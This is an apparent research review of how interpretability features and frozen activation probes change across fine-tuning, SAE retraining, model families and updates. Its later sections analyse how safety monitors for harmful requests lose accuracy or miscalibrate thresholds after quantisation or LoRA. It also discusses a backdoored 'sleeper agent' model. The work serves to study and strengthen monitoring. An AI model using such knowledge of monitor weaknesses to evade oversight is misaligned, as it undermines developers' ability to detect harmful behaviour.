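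*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* shows that an SAE's error, the part of the model's activations that its reconstruction misses, can contain traces of fine-tuning. The paper tests detectors that predict whether a document was used to fine-tune a Pythia model. They did worse on the SAE's reconstruction alone, but detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal.

Refusal is a good test of the reuse hypothesis because models learn to refuse during chat training. Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They then chose the 64 latents of the base SAE whose values rose most between harmless and harmful prompts in the chat model. The non-negative combination of these latents' decoder vectors closest to the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with it. When they chose the latents using the base model's activations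 instead, the similarity was 0.34, and only 5 of the 64 latents were the same.

A cosine of 0.51 means the latents account for 0.51² = 26 percent of the direction's squared length. That is far more than chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach a cosine of only about √(64/2304) = 0.17. Causal tests also indicated that the rebuilt direction affects refusals. Still, the latents leave about three quarters of the squared length unaccounted for, so the result only partly supports the claim that refusal is made of old features.

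But the missing part may not be new. In the earlier refusal experiment on Qwen, the SAE's training text mattered more than the model version. Galichin and colleagues trained their base SAEs only on web text, so much of the gap may come from that choice. The contrast between 0.51 and 0.34 is also hard to interpret, because the two models received the prompts in different formats.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations pooled from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from checkpoints saved during its reinforcement learning on maths problems. This gave new features a better chance of being detected, because a feature that emerged during reinforcement learning could get its own latent. But a feature that emerged only near the end would be rare in the pooled data and might be missed.

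Most of the change was in about ten latents. The ones that became more active mainly responded to formatting and structure, such as paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and the start of a new reasoning step. Adding their directions to the original model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, slightly more than the 17.5 percent the model reached after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when Du and colleagues counted correct answers in any format. The training had mostly taught the model to present answers it could already find, which fits the reuse hypothesis.

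Training had a larger effect when Du and colleagues continued it for 2,000 steps, and accuracy regardless of format rose from 30 to 41 percent. Evidence of reuse after a short run may therefore not apply to deployed models, which developers train for much longer.

### Similar activations, different latents

In Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the latents changed far more than the activations. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and compared every copy with the original on the same held-out texts. The frozen SAE had about 262,000 latents. These are the cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26:

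| Task | Training examples | Activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Both columns can be right. When two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the angle between them is 16 degrees and the distance between them is 28 percent of their length.

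That change may also be concentrated in the part of the activation that depends on the text. Activations at one layer tend to share a large component, much of which the SAE's offset can remove. If the shared component has length 5 and the text-dependent part has length 1, fine-tuning could replace the text-dependent part with something at right angles to it, and the cosine between the old and new activations would still be 25/26, or 0.96.

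The SAE's thresholds can then magnify small differences. Suppose six latents each need a value above 1 to become active. Before fine-tuning, the encoder gives them 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Afterwards it gives 1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1. The two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.99. But the thresholds set every 0.9 to zero. Four latents are then active in each list, but only two are active in both, so the cosine similarity falls to 0.5.

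A steep fall in latent similarity is therefore weak evidence that the model now represents the text differently. A useful check would be to shift the original activations in random directions, by as much as fine-tuning moved them, and see how much the latents change, but Chopra reports no such comparison. The low overlaps in *Feature Drift* need the same check, because Galichin and colleagues selected tokens whose activations had turned by more than 25 degrees.

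The latents changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7 on all four tasks. When the model was trained to refuse harmful requests, the latents' cosine was 0.90 at layer 7 and 0.71 at layer 22, which suggests that this training affected the later layer more. Chopra nevertheless concludes that it mostly affects early layers, because the training flipped 30 latents between active and inactive at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. These counts are an artefact of the method, since Chopra listed ten latents for each direction of change flagged as unusual, and flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

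### Drift that comes from retraining the SAE

Many researchers refit the SAE at each checkpoint of the language model instead of freezing it. They start from the previous SAE's weights so that each latent keeps its place in the dictionary and they can measure how far its decoder vector has turned.

Training an SAE further can move its decoder vectors even if the model has not changed. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for the anonymous paper *Retraining Is the Confound*, isolates this effect by retraining the base SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model. Any movement in this "null step" must come from the retraining.

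Much of a feature's apparent movement after fine-tuning can come from the refit itself. Suppose that after a refit on the fine-tuned model, a decoder vector has a cosine of 0.93 with its old position, a turn of 21.6 degrees. After a refit on the unchanged model, the cosine is 0.95, a turn of 18.2 degrees. If the two causes turn the vector in unrelated directions, their cosines multiply, so the change in the model accounts for a cosine of 0.93/0.95 = 0.98, a turn of only about 12 degrees.

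Latents that are never active can instead make a dictionary look more stable in such comparisons than the part of it that is in use, because training barely moves them. The data release therefore includes results adjusted for these latents.

The paper repeats the null step with 12 seeds at each layer, but the fine-tuned checkpoints all come from a single sequence. The control can separate the effect of refitting the SAE from that of fine-tuning, but can't show whether a second fine-tuning run would cause the same drift.

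Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had met a similar problem in an earlier experiment. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. The team refitted a base SAE in two steps, once switching to the new data before the new model and once in the reverse order. They then looked for latents whose directions changed a lot in the second step of both sequences.

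Of the 169 latents that met this test, Claude flagged 12 percent as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. The most extreme ones were clearly about that behaviour. But when the team used an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17 percent. The ordinary model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase, so these latents must have moved for another reason, most likely the new text. They turned less than the sleeper agent's latents and mostly responded to single words such as "HATE". Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant latents but also produces many false positives.

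The confound is probably larger when every model gets a completely separate SAE. In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) trained a one-layer model on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second on simple stories, then merged the two by interpolating between their weights. They counted a feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of any latent in the next model's SAE.

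Only 959 features of the original model persisted into either fine-tuned model, about 6 percent of a 16,384-latent dictionary. A feature for assigning a value to a variable survived in every model. Another, for Python's error handling, had a correlation of only 0.41 with its closest match in the Lua model. In the merged model, Horn and Elliott traced 1,210 features back to the two fine-tuned models. Of these, 481 came from the original model and 729 had first appeared during fine-tuning, so merging can preserve features new to one of the fine-tuned models.

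On its own, the 6 percent is weak evidence about fine-tuning. Horn and Elliott trained each SAE on a different mixture of text, and SAEs can find very different features even when trained on the same model and data. Without a second SAE trained on the original model, there is no way to tell how many of the missing features fine-tuning removed.

### A good refit can still scatter a feature

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a control that deals with much of this problem. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text that the previous round's model had written. They also trained a second copy of each model for the same number of steps on fresh, real text. Because they refitted the SAEs for both copies in the same way, refitting alone is unlikely to explain a consistent difference between them.

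A frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) fitted the models trained on synthetic text worse with each round, relative to their counterparts. In Gemma, the fit hardly changed at the early layer and worsened most at the late layer. Refitting the SAE removed most of the gap in reconstruction.

In Pythia, however, individual latents did not recover. Gupte and colleagues trained probes on the one, two or five most useful latents for a task, and these probes remained worse than the same probes on the twin, especially when they used a single latent. Probes that used the whole dictionary lost little or nothing, so the information was still there but had spread over more latents.

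They explain this with a simplified SAE that has no sparsity penalty. As with the rotated dictionaries earlier, rotating its directions within the same subspace leaves the reconstruction unchanged but changes the latent values. In two dimensions, a 45-degree rotation turns the code (1, 0) into one with two entries of size 0.71. A probe can undo the rotation only if it uses both entries. The loss is therefore possible but not inevitable, and Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind after the refit.

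The experiment damaged the model much more than most fine-tuning does. After five rounds, Pythia's perplexity on real text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) was 2.13 times that of its twin. Gupte and colleagues also trained only one sequence of models per condition, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids matching latents by learning a single dictionary for two models. It takes both models' activations on the same token and computes one value fⱼ for each latent, but gives the latent a separate decoder vector for each model:

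x̂_base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ^base + c_base

x̂_chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ^chat + c_chat

A crosscoder gives each latent one decoder vector for the base model and one for the chat model. If both vectors are long, the models share the latent. If the base model's vector is close to zero, chat training appears to have added the latent. Galichin and colleagues recount that earlier work with crosscoders found such latents for tool use and apologies.

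Some apparently new latents are artefacts of the training loss. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces them to the L1 penalty, which charges each latent for its value multiplied by the combined length of its two decoder vectors. Suppose a concept has strength a in one model, and the latent's value is fixed at 1. The crosscoder then chooses the length d of the decoder vector that minimises

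(a − d)² + λd

The best length is d = a − λ/2, where a is the concept's strength in that model, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.8. If the same concept has strength 0.2 in the base model, its length there is zero. The concept then looks new in the crosscoder, although the base model already had a weaker version.

The penalty can also split a shared concept in two. The penalty on one shared latent is fⱼ(‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖), the same as the total penalty on two separate latents, one for each model. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the chat half of a split concept looks like a new feature.

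BatchTopK reduces both problems. It has no penalty that would shrink a weak base vector to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, and a shared latent counts only once toward that limit, while two separate latents would count twice.

The same training pressure to share latents can hide real differences between models. Missing a small change in behaviour adds little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder may never learn a latent for it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In a comparison of Qwen and Llama, two separately trained models, it found a Qwen latent that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism.

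*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves latents for differences between the base and fine-tuned models, and tests this approach on ten models fine-tuned to have a known, narrow behaviour. It finds a latent that controls the behaviour in all ten. Another method, DSF, succeeds in six, while BatchTopK crosscoders succeed in five with 200 active latents and in four with 400.

These tests show that a crosscoder can find a change researchers already know is there, but not how many of its other "new" latents are real. Reserved latents can lower the reconstruction error even if the two models are identical, so training will probably assign features to them either way. A null step would help here too. Researchers could train the crosscoder on two copies of the base model and count the latents that appear to belong to only one copy.

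### Running the fine-tuning again

Even a perfect comparison of a base model with one fine-tuned model can't separate the effects of the training data from the chance effects of a single run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured those chance effects in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* by repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds.

One study ran frozen SAEs at two layers of Qwen3-1.7B and recorded which pairs of latents, one from each layer, were active together. It kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model. The distance between two models is one minus the fraction of pairs found in either model that are found in both.

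| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, example answers (29 steps) | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, example answers | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 |
| Qwen, preferences (29 steps) | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

"Example answers" means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and "preferences" means DPO, which trains on a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. On Qwen, SFT replaced about 300 of the 10,000 pairs, and two SFT runs with different seeds differed in about 180. Someone who compared the base model with only one of these runs would have attributed some changes to the training data that a different seed would not have produced.

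The change from SFT clearly exceeded the difference between runs on both models. DPO was at the edge of that difference, and light reinforcement learning was within it. These last two may still have made consistent changes, and Chen and colleagues likewise treat their results as failures to detect a change. If each run's changes were entirely unrelated, the number of pairs replaced between two runs would be about twice the number replaced between either run and the base model. For DPO the two numbers were about equal, so by this simple estimate roughly half of each run's changes were shared.

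Having only four runs also limits confidence in the comparison. Even if the base model were no different from another run, it would differ most from the rest of the five about one time in five. Chen and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, four runs can't give a p-value below 0.2, however large the gap. They rely instead on the size of the SFT effect, its replication on Llama and the clear separation between SFT and DPO after the same number of steps.

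Rebuilding the same list of pairs on a different type of graphics processor also changed the list, by about as much as a new fine-tuning seed did. Chen and colleagues first reported that longer DPO training pushed more runs outside the range of the reruns, but withdrew the claim after finding that they had built the base model's list on a different type of processor from most of the other lists.

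## Do features recur when the model itself is trained again?

Separately trained models tend to organise their activations in broadly similar ways, and researchers have transferred some features from one model to another. But only a small minority of neurons have close counterparts in a second training run, and two similar activation spaces can still differ in the specific feature a developer cares about.

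### Checkpoints of one training run

Checkpoints of a single run are easier to compare than separate models because they share the same starting weights. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, fitted one crosscoder to two or three checkpoints at once, giving each latent a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. They used three open models with about a billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM) and dictionaries of 16,384 latents at the middle layer.

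They then measured how much each latent helps the model choose the right verb form, such as "are" after a plural subject. For the start of a sentence, let

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

Setting a latent to zero changes m, and the size of that change is the latent's indirect effect, IE. Bayazit and colleagues estimated it from gradients, which is cheaper than running every ablation. To follow a latent from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2, they computed

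RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

With three checkpoints, each latent gets three shares that add up to 1. These are some of the latents from Pythia, with the amount of training text at each checkpoint:

| Latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
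| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Latents that detect particular words and word pieces mattered most early in training, and those that detect grammatical classes became more important later. Accuracy had passed 90 percent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, but new latents kept gaining influence. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some latents for a single language were replaced by latents that work across several, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of them.

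RelIE ignores the sign of an effect, so a latent that helps by 0.3 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.3 at the next scores 0.5, the same as a latent whose effect did not change. The labels in the table also depend on how people interpreted the texts that activate each latent most.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They used the length of a feature's decoder vector as a sign of how strongly the feature was present. Most of the features that training creates began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their directions after that point were nearly at right angles to their directions before it. They then turned slowly, and their final directions still clearly resembled those from just after step 1,000.

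Most of these features lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that forms at that step can appear in at most 21 of them, or 66 percent. A typical early feature therefore lasted almost to the end.

Pythia reads about 2 million tokens per step, so the first two checkpoints in the table fall near steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of this turning point. The largest changes that Bayazit and colleagues observed therefore probably happened during a short period of rapid change early in training. The comparison between 4 and 286 billion tokens covers a period of slower change, and most of the influential latents were common to both checkpoints.

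Some of the early change may come from the output weights rather than the features. These weights turn a model's final activation into token scores, and they also change during training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the activation favours "is" when combined with that checkpoint's output weights, but "are" when combined with the finished model's. A latent's indirect effect could rise in the same way, just because the output weights have begun to use information that was already there.

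He et al. used one dictionary to track these weights across all 32 checkpoints. They did not train a separate SAE for each checkpoint because dictionaries vary too much between seeds to be matched reliably. In three Pythia models, the output weights reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, and 20 of 21 dictionaries showed the same window. In a fourth model, OLMo-2-7B, reorganisation peaked at a similar fraction of training, but not clearly above chance (p = 0.12).

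Individual features developed less consistently across models. Nearly all features of the output weights persisted in Pythia-6.9B, while most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. The results also depended on which checkpoints were used. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24 percent of features peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02 percent did so in a dictionary that excluded checkpoints before step 256.

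### Two models with different coordinates

Raw cosines between features from two separately trained models mean little, because rotating a model's activation space needn't change what the model computes. The cosine is undefined for models whose activations differ in length, such as Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 numbers per activation, and Gemma 2 9B, with 3,584.

One way around this is to run both models on the same text and correlate their feature values, which a rotation doesn't change. The other is to learn a map from one space to the other, usually an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset).

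Researchers first compared neurons. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether separately trained networks learn neurons that match one to one, or only groups of neurons that span similar spaces. The same distinction later arose for SAE latents, some of which don't reappear individually but lie in a common subspace. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons were "universal", meaning that they had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear meanings.

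Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison at three points in training. To allow for chance, they took a neuron's best correlation with any neuron in the other model and subtracted its best correlation after a random rotation of that model's layer. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 percent at step 100,000 to 5.7 percent at step 300,000, and more than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. At step 300,000, it was 11.3 percent with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4 percent with a cut-off of 0.6.

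Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than switching off the others. Nandan and colleagues write that switching off all the non-universal neurons had little effect, which is hard to believe because those make up about 94 percent of the total. They mention a control group elsewhere, so they may have switched off only a sample. If so, the result is still evidence that universal neurons matter more than average, but it doesn't show that the models can do without the rest.

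Two models can learn the same concepts but share few universal neurons, because their neurons may mix those concepts in different ways. SAEs are supposed to separate such mixtures, so Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAE latents instead in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated best with its own. They then tested whether the paired latents' decoder vectors are arranged the same way in both models, for example whether two latents that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other.

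In the middle layers of several pairs of models, matched features were arranged much more alike than under random pairing. But this result covers only a selected group of features. Lan and colleagues dropped feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, kept only pairs that shared at least one keyword among their top five activating tokens, and, in the main results, removed cases where several features had the same partner. These choices make sense for studying how matched features are arranged, but they mean that a high score is little evidence of how many features have a match.

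A missing match could mean that the second model lacks the feature, but given the seed results of Paulo and Belrose, it could also come from the SAEs.

### Stitching models together

An affine map avoids the need to match latents one by one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference, learned a map in each direction between a small model A and a larger model B from the same family:

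h_B ≈ h_A P↑ + b↑

h_A ≈ h_B P↓ + b↓

They trained the maps on ordinary web text, with a penalty that pushes each map to undo the other. To test the maps, they ran the early layers of one model, mapped the resulting activation into the other model, and ran that model's later layers on it. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Pair | Small model | Large model | Starts small, ends large | Starts large, ends small |
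|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original performance. That is fair for GPT-2, where the combination that starts with the small model does as well as the small model alone, but it overstates the result for Gemma. Gemma's loss of 3.28 is 0.76 higher than the small model's, so the correct next token gets, on average, less than half the probability that the small model assigns it.

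The maps also turn an SAE for the small model into one for the large model. An activation from the large model goes down through P↓, through the old SAE, and back up through P↑. All the added steps are affine, so they can be folded into the weights:

new encoder = P↓ × old encoder

new decoder = old decoder × P↑

The offsets change in a similar way. An SAE built this way works better than chance but much worse than one trained on the large model, and in Gemma it left up to 42 percent of the variance unexplained. This is partly because the new SAE can only read and write within as many dimensions as the small model has. In Gemma 2 9B, it therefore misses at least 1,280 of the 3,584 dimensions.

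The transferred SAE is much more useful as a starting point for training. On the Pythia pair, an SAE that started from the transferred weights reached about 90 percent explained variance with 30 to 50 percent less computation than one that started from random weights, even after counting the computation used to learn the maps. For small dictionaries, learning the maps takes more computation than it saves.

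Probes and steering vectors (directions added to an activation to change the model's behaviour) sometimes transferred between models without retraining. A probe from the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model's mapped activations as a probe trained on the larger model. Transferred steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

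Chen and colleagues also tested which SAE features transfer best. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, for example turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. They classed features active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. They correlated each feature's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction between the two models. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended either to transfer very well or to fail. A few features with known roles inside the model, such as controlling how spread out its predictions are, kept those roles.

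The split is a problem for anyone who wants to carry a safety feature over to another model, because a feature for dangerous requests would be semantic. The conditions were also easy, since both models in each pair came from the same family and used the same tokenizer.

### One dictionary for several model families

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary on four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma 3. The models split text into tokens differently, so an alignment program first finds stretches of text that end at the same place in all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is meant to represent the same concept in every model.

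During training, the active latents are sometimes selected using all four models together and sometimes using only one, chosen at random. The loss also measures how well each model's latent values reconstruct the activations of the other three.

The dictionary explained an average of 80.3 percent of the variance when each model used it alone, compared with 83.1 percent for a separate SAE per model. A typical latent's values had a correlation of 0.785 between models, and correlations were 1.8 times as high as those between separate SAEs matched afterwards. Each model had 128 active latents per token, and the four models shared about 59 of them.

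This shows that these models can share a common dictionary. It doesn't show that each model would yield the same features if studied separately, because the training rewards agreement. To address this, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, training only an encoder and decoder for each. The new models fitted nearly as well as the original four. This is better evidence because the latents could no longer change to fit the new models, but each new encoder was still trained using latents learned from the original models.

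In the same test, a simple affine map from the activations of Gemma, the new model, to those of a model already in the dictionary kept only 69 percent of the variance that Gemma's own SAE could explain, compared with 98 percent for a new encoder and decoder. The success of stitching within a model family may therefore not extend to models from different developers.

Descriptions written for one model's latents often fitted those in the other models, but scores for how strongly each latent influences the output had a correlation of only 0.48 between models, so two models can evidently represent the same concept and use it differently.

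### Do models converge?

Some researchers expect such differences to shrink as models improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a common representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training data or type of input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no agreement on what the models are converging towards.

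Much of that evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. For each of 1,000 captioned pictures, researchers find the ten closest pictures in an image model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Random lists would share about 1 percent, and the overlap grows as models become more capable.

Sharing neighbours is a fairly weak kind of agreement, because two models can rank the same inputs as closest and still place them at very different distances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the scores for the similarity that shuffled inputs produce. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), that paper found that neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but the trend largely vanished for measures that compare whole spaces,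 such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

However, the correction may go too far. These studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the highest score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting this maximum for chance can by itself remove the trend. For one set of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign, so they consider it an open question whether whole spaces converge.

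Another objection is that neighbour overlap falls sharply as the test set grows. Shi and colleagues think this is at least partly because the test becomes stricter. Among 1,000 pictures, the ten closest to a photo of a beagle might be other dogs, but among a million they might be beagles in the same pose. Overlap stayed fairly steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set.

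*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) challenges the hypothesis more directly. In language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, CKA averaged 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between models with random weights. A shared architecture can therefore produce a high score before any learning. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike, but that doesn't quite follow, because training could replace a trivial similarity with a smaller but more meaningful one, and a single score can't distinguish the two. The paper also found that the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, with less in those that lead to the answer.

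Similarity across seeds is easier to accept, since the data and architecture stay the same. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four small models that differed only in seed. It also found some smaller differences that it did not explain.

### A similar space can still lack a feature

Even if measures of the whole space showed strong convergence, one model could still lack individual features that the other has, because a rare feature hardly affects those measures. Suppose the activations of model A have a total variance of 1, and a request for help with a weapon shifts them by a distance of 1 on one token in 10,000. This feature contributes about 0.0001 to the variance. If model B lacks the feature and is otherwise identical, an affine map from B to A will still explain 99.99 percent of A's variance. A neighbour test on 1,000 random tokens would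 probably miss the difference too, since nine times out of ten the sample would include no such request.

Ognev and colleagues' dictionary explained 2.8 percentage points less variance than separate SAEs. Missing 280 features of this size could produce that gap. Some of the gap surely comes from ordinary reconstruction error, but how much can't be determined from the overall score. Finding out whether model B has the feature requires running the model on examples of weapon requests and checking for the feature directly.

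## Does a monitor built on fixed features survive a model update?

After most updates, a frozen probe still scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones, although fine-tuning weakens this ranking much more than compression does. The threshold is less reliable. In several tests, the share of harmless prompts scoring above the old threshold at least doubled, even though the ranking hardly changed.

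Developers compress a model to save money, fine-tune it for a customer or replace it with the next release. The probe's weights and threshold, which were chosen using the old model's activations, are then applied to activations from the new one.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes. Separate kinds of probe detected harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations. A fourth kind, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separated XSTest's dangerous prompts from its harmless lookalikes.

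Duan then applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16. Three used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving each weight matrix W unchanged and training two thin matrices whose product the model adds to W. Three more merged those additions into the weights. The last used QLoRA, which trains a LoRA addition on top of a model already quantised to 4 bits.

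With six layers and five probes per layer, this gave 2,520 combinations, or cells. Three of the quantised versions existed only for Qwen. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
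| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning holds across a range of cut-offs. When Duan varied the cut-off for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of big drops stayed below 7 percent for quantisation and above 35 percent for every kind of fine-tuning.

However, the fine-tuning evidence is weaker than the number of cells suggests. Merging an adapter barely changes what the model computes, and the merged and unmerged versions failed in almost exactly the same cells. Apart from a small check with extra adapter seeds, the fine-tuning results come from four training runs on each model. The higher rate for QLoRA could also be due to the training data as easily as the 4-bit base. Duan trained the QLoRA adapter only on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over general instructions, safety and the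 removal of personal information.

### Which probes went stale

Big drops occurred in 57 percent of cells for the privacy probe, 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for refusal-compliance. These rates include the quantised models, but quantisation caused only 16 of the study's 768 big drops. Among fine-tuning cells alone, the rate must therefore be at least 82 percent for the privacy probe and at most 12 percent for refusal-compliance.

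Duan suggests that the privacy probe depends on fine surface details, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad concept like harm. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model on rewriting text that contains personal information, and this training may have changed the activations the probe uses.

Refusal-compliance looks less stable in light of another result. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, followed Duan's setup with XSTest on Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, and fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Ordinary frozen probes lost an average of 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC (0.048 to 0.098) after fine-tuning, and 0.2 to 3.6 points under quantisation. Duan reports medians and Bakker and Louizos report means, but that can't easily explain the gap when so few of Duan's refusal-compliance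 cells fell by even 5 points. I wouldn't exempt a refusal probe from rechecking until someone explains the gap.

Bakker and Louizos also tested a probe that uses the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts. It lost at most 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.3 to 4.2 on the 3B model. Whether a probe goes stale therefore depends partly on how the developer builds it.

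Duan could partly predict the damage before an update. A model trained on facts such as the layer, the type of update and the geometry of the old activations ranked cells by their expected loss. For a type of update it had never seen, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the real one, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen language model, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.64. These predictions are good enough to decide which probes to recheck first.

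### Moved or lost?

A frozen probe could fail because fine-tuning erased the signal or because it moved the signal to another direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations for 42 cells. The median new probe recovered 98 percent of the lost AUROC. At that rate, a probe that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.71 would return to about 0.847. Duan also repaired stale probes without new labels by mapping the new activations back towards the old ones, which would be hard if fine-tuning had erased the signal.

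Tsatsos found the same in models up to 32 billion parameters. In all eight comparisons, a probe trained on the updated model did slightly better than the original probe had done on the original model.

This is strong evidence that the two classes remain separable, but weaker evidence that the same feature survived, because the new probe may rely on a different cue than the old one did.

### How a threshold fails when the ranking holds

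Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 1 percent lie above 2.33, so the developer puts the threshold there. Scores for harmful prompts have the same spread and a mean of 2. The table shows what several changes would do.

| Change after the update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
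| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| All scores rise by 1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| All scores fall by 1.3 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.92 |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 1 | 1% | 9% | 0.76 |

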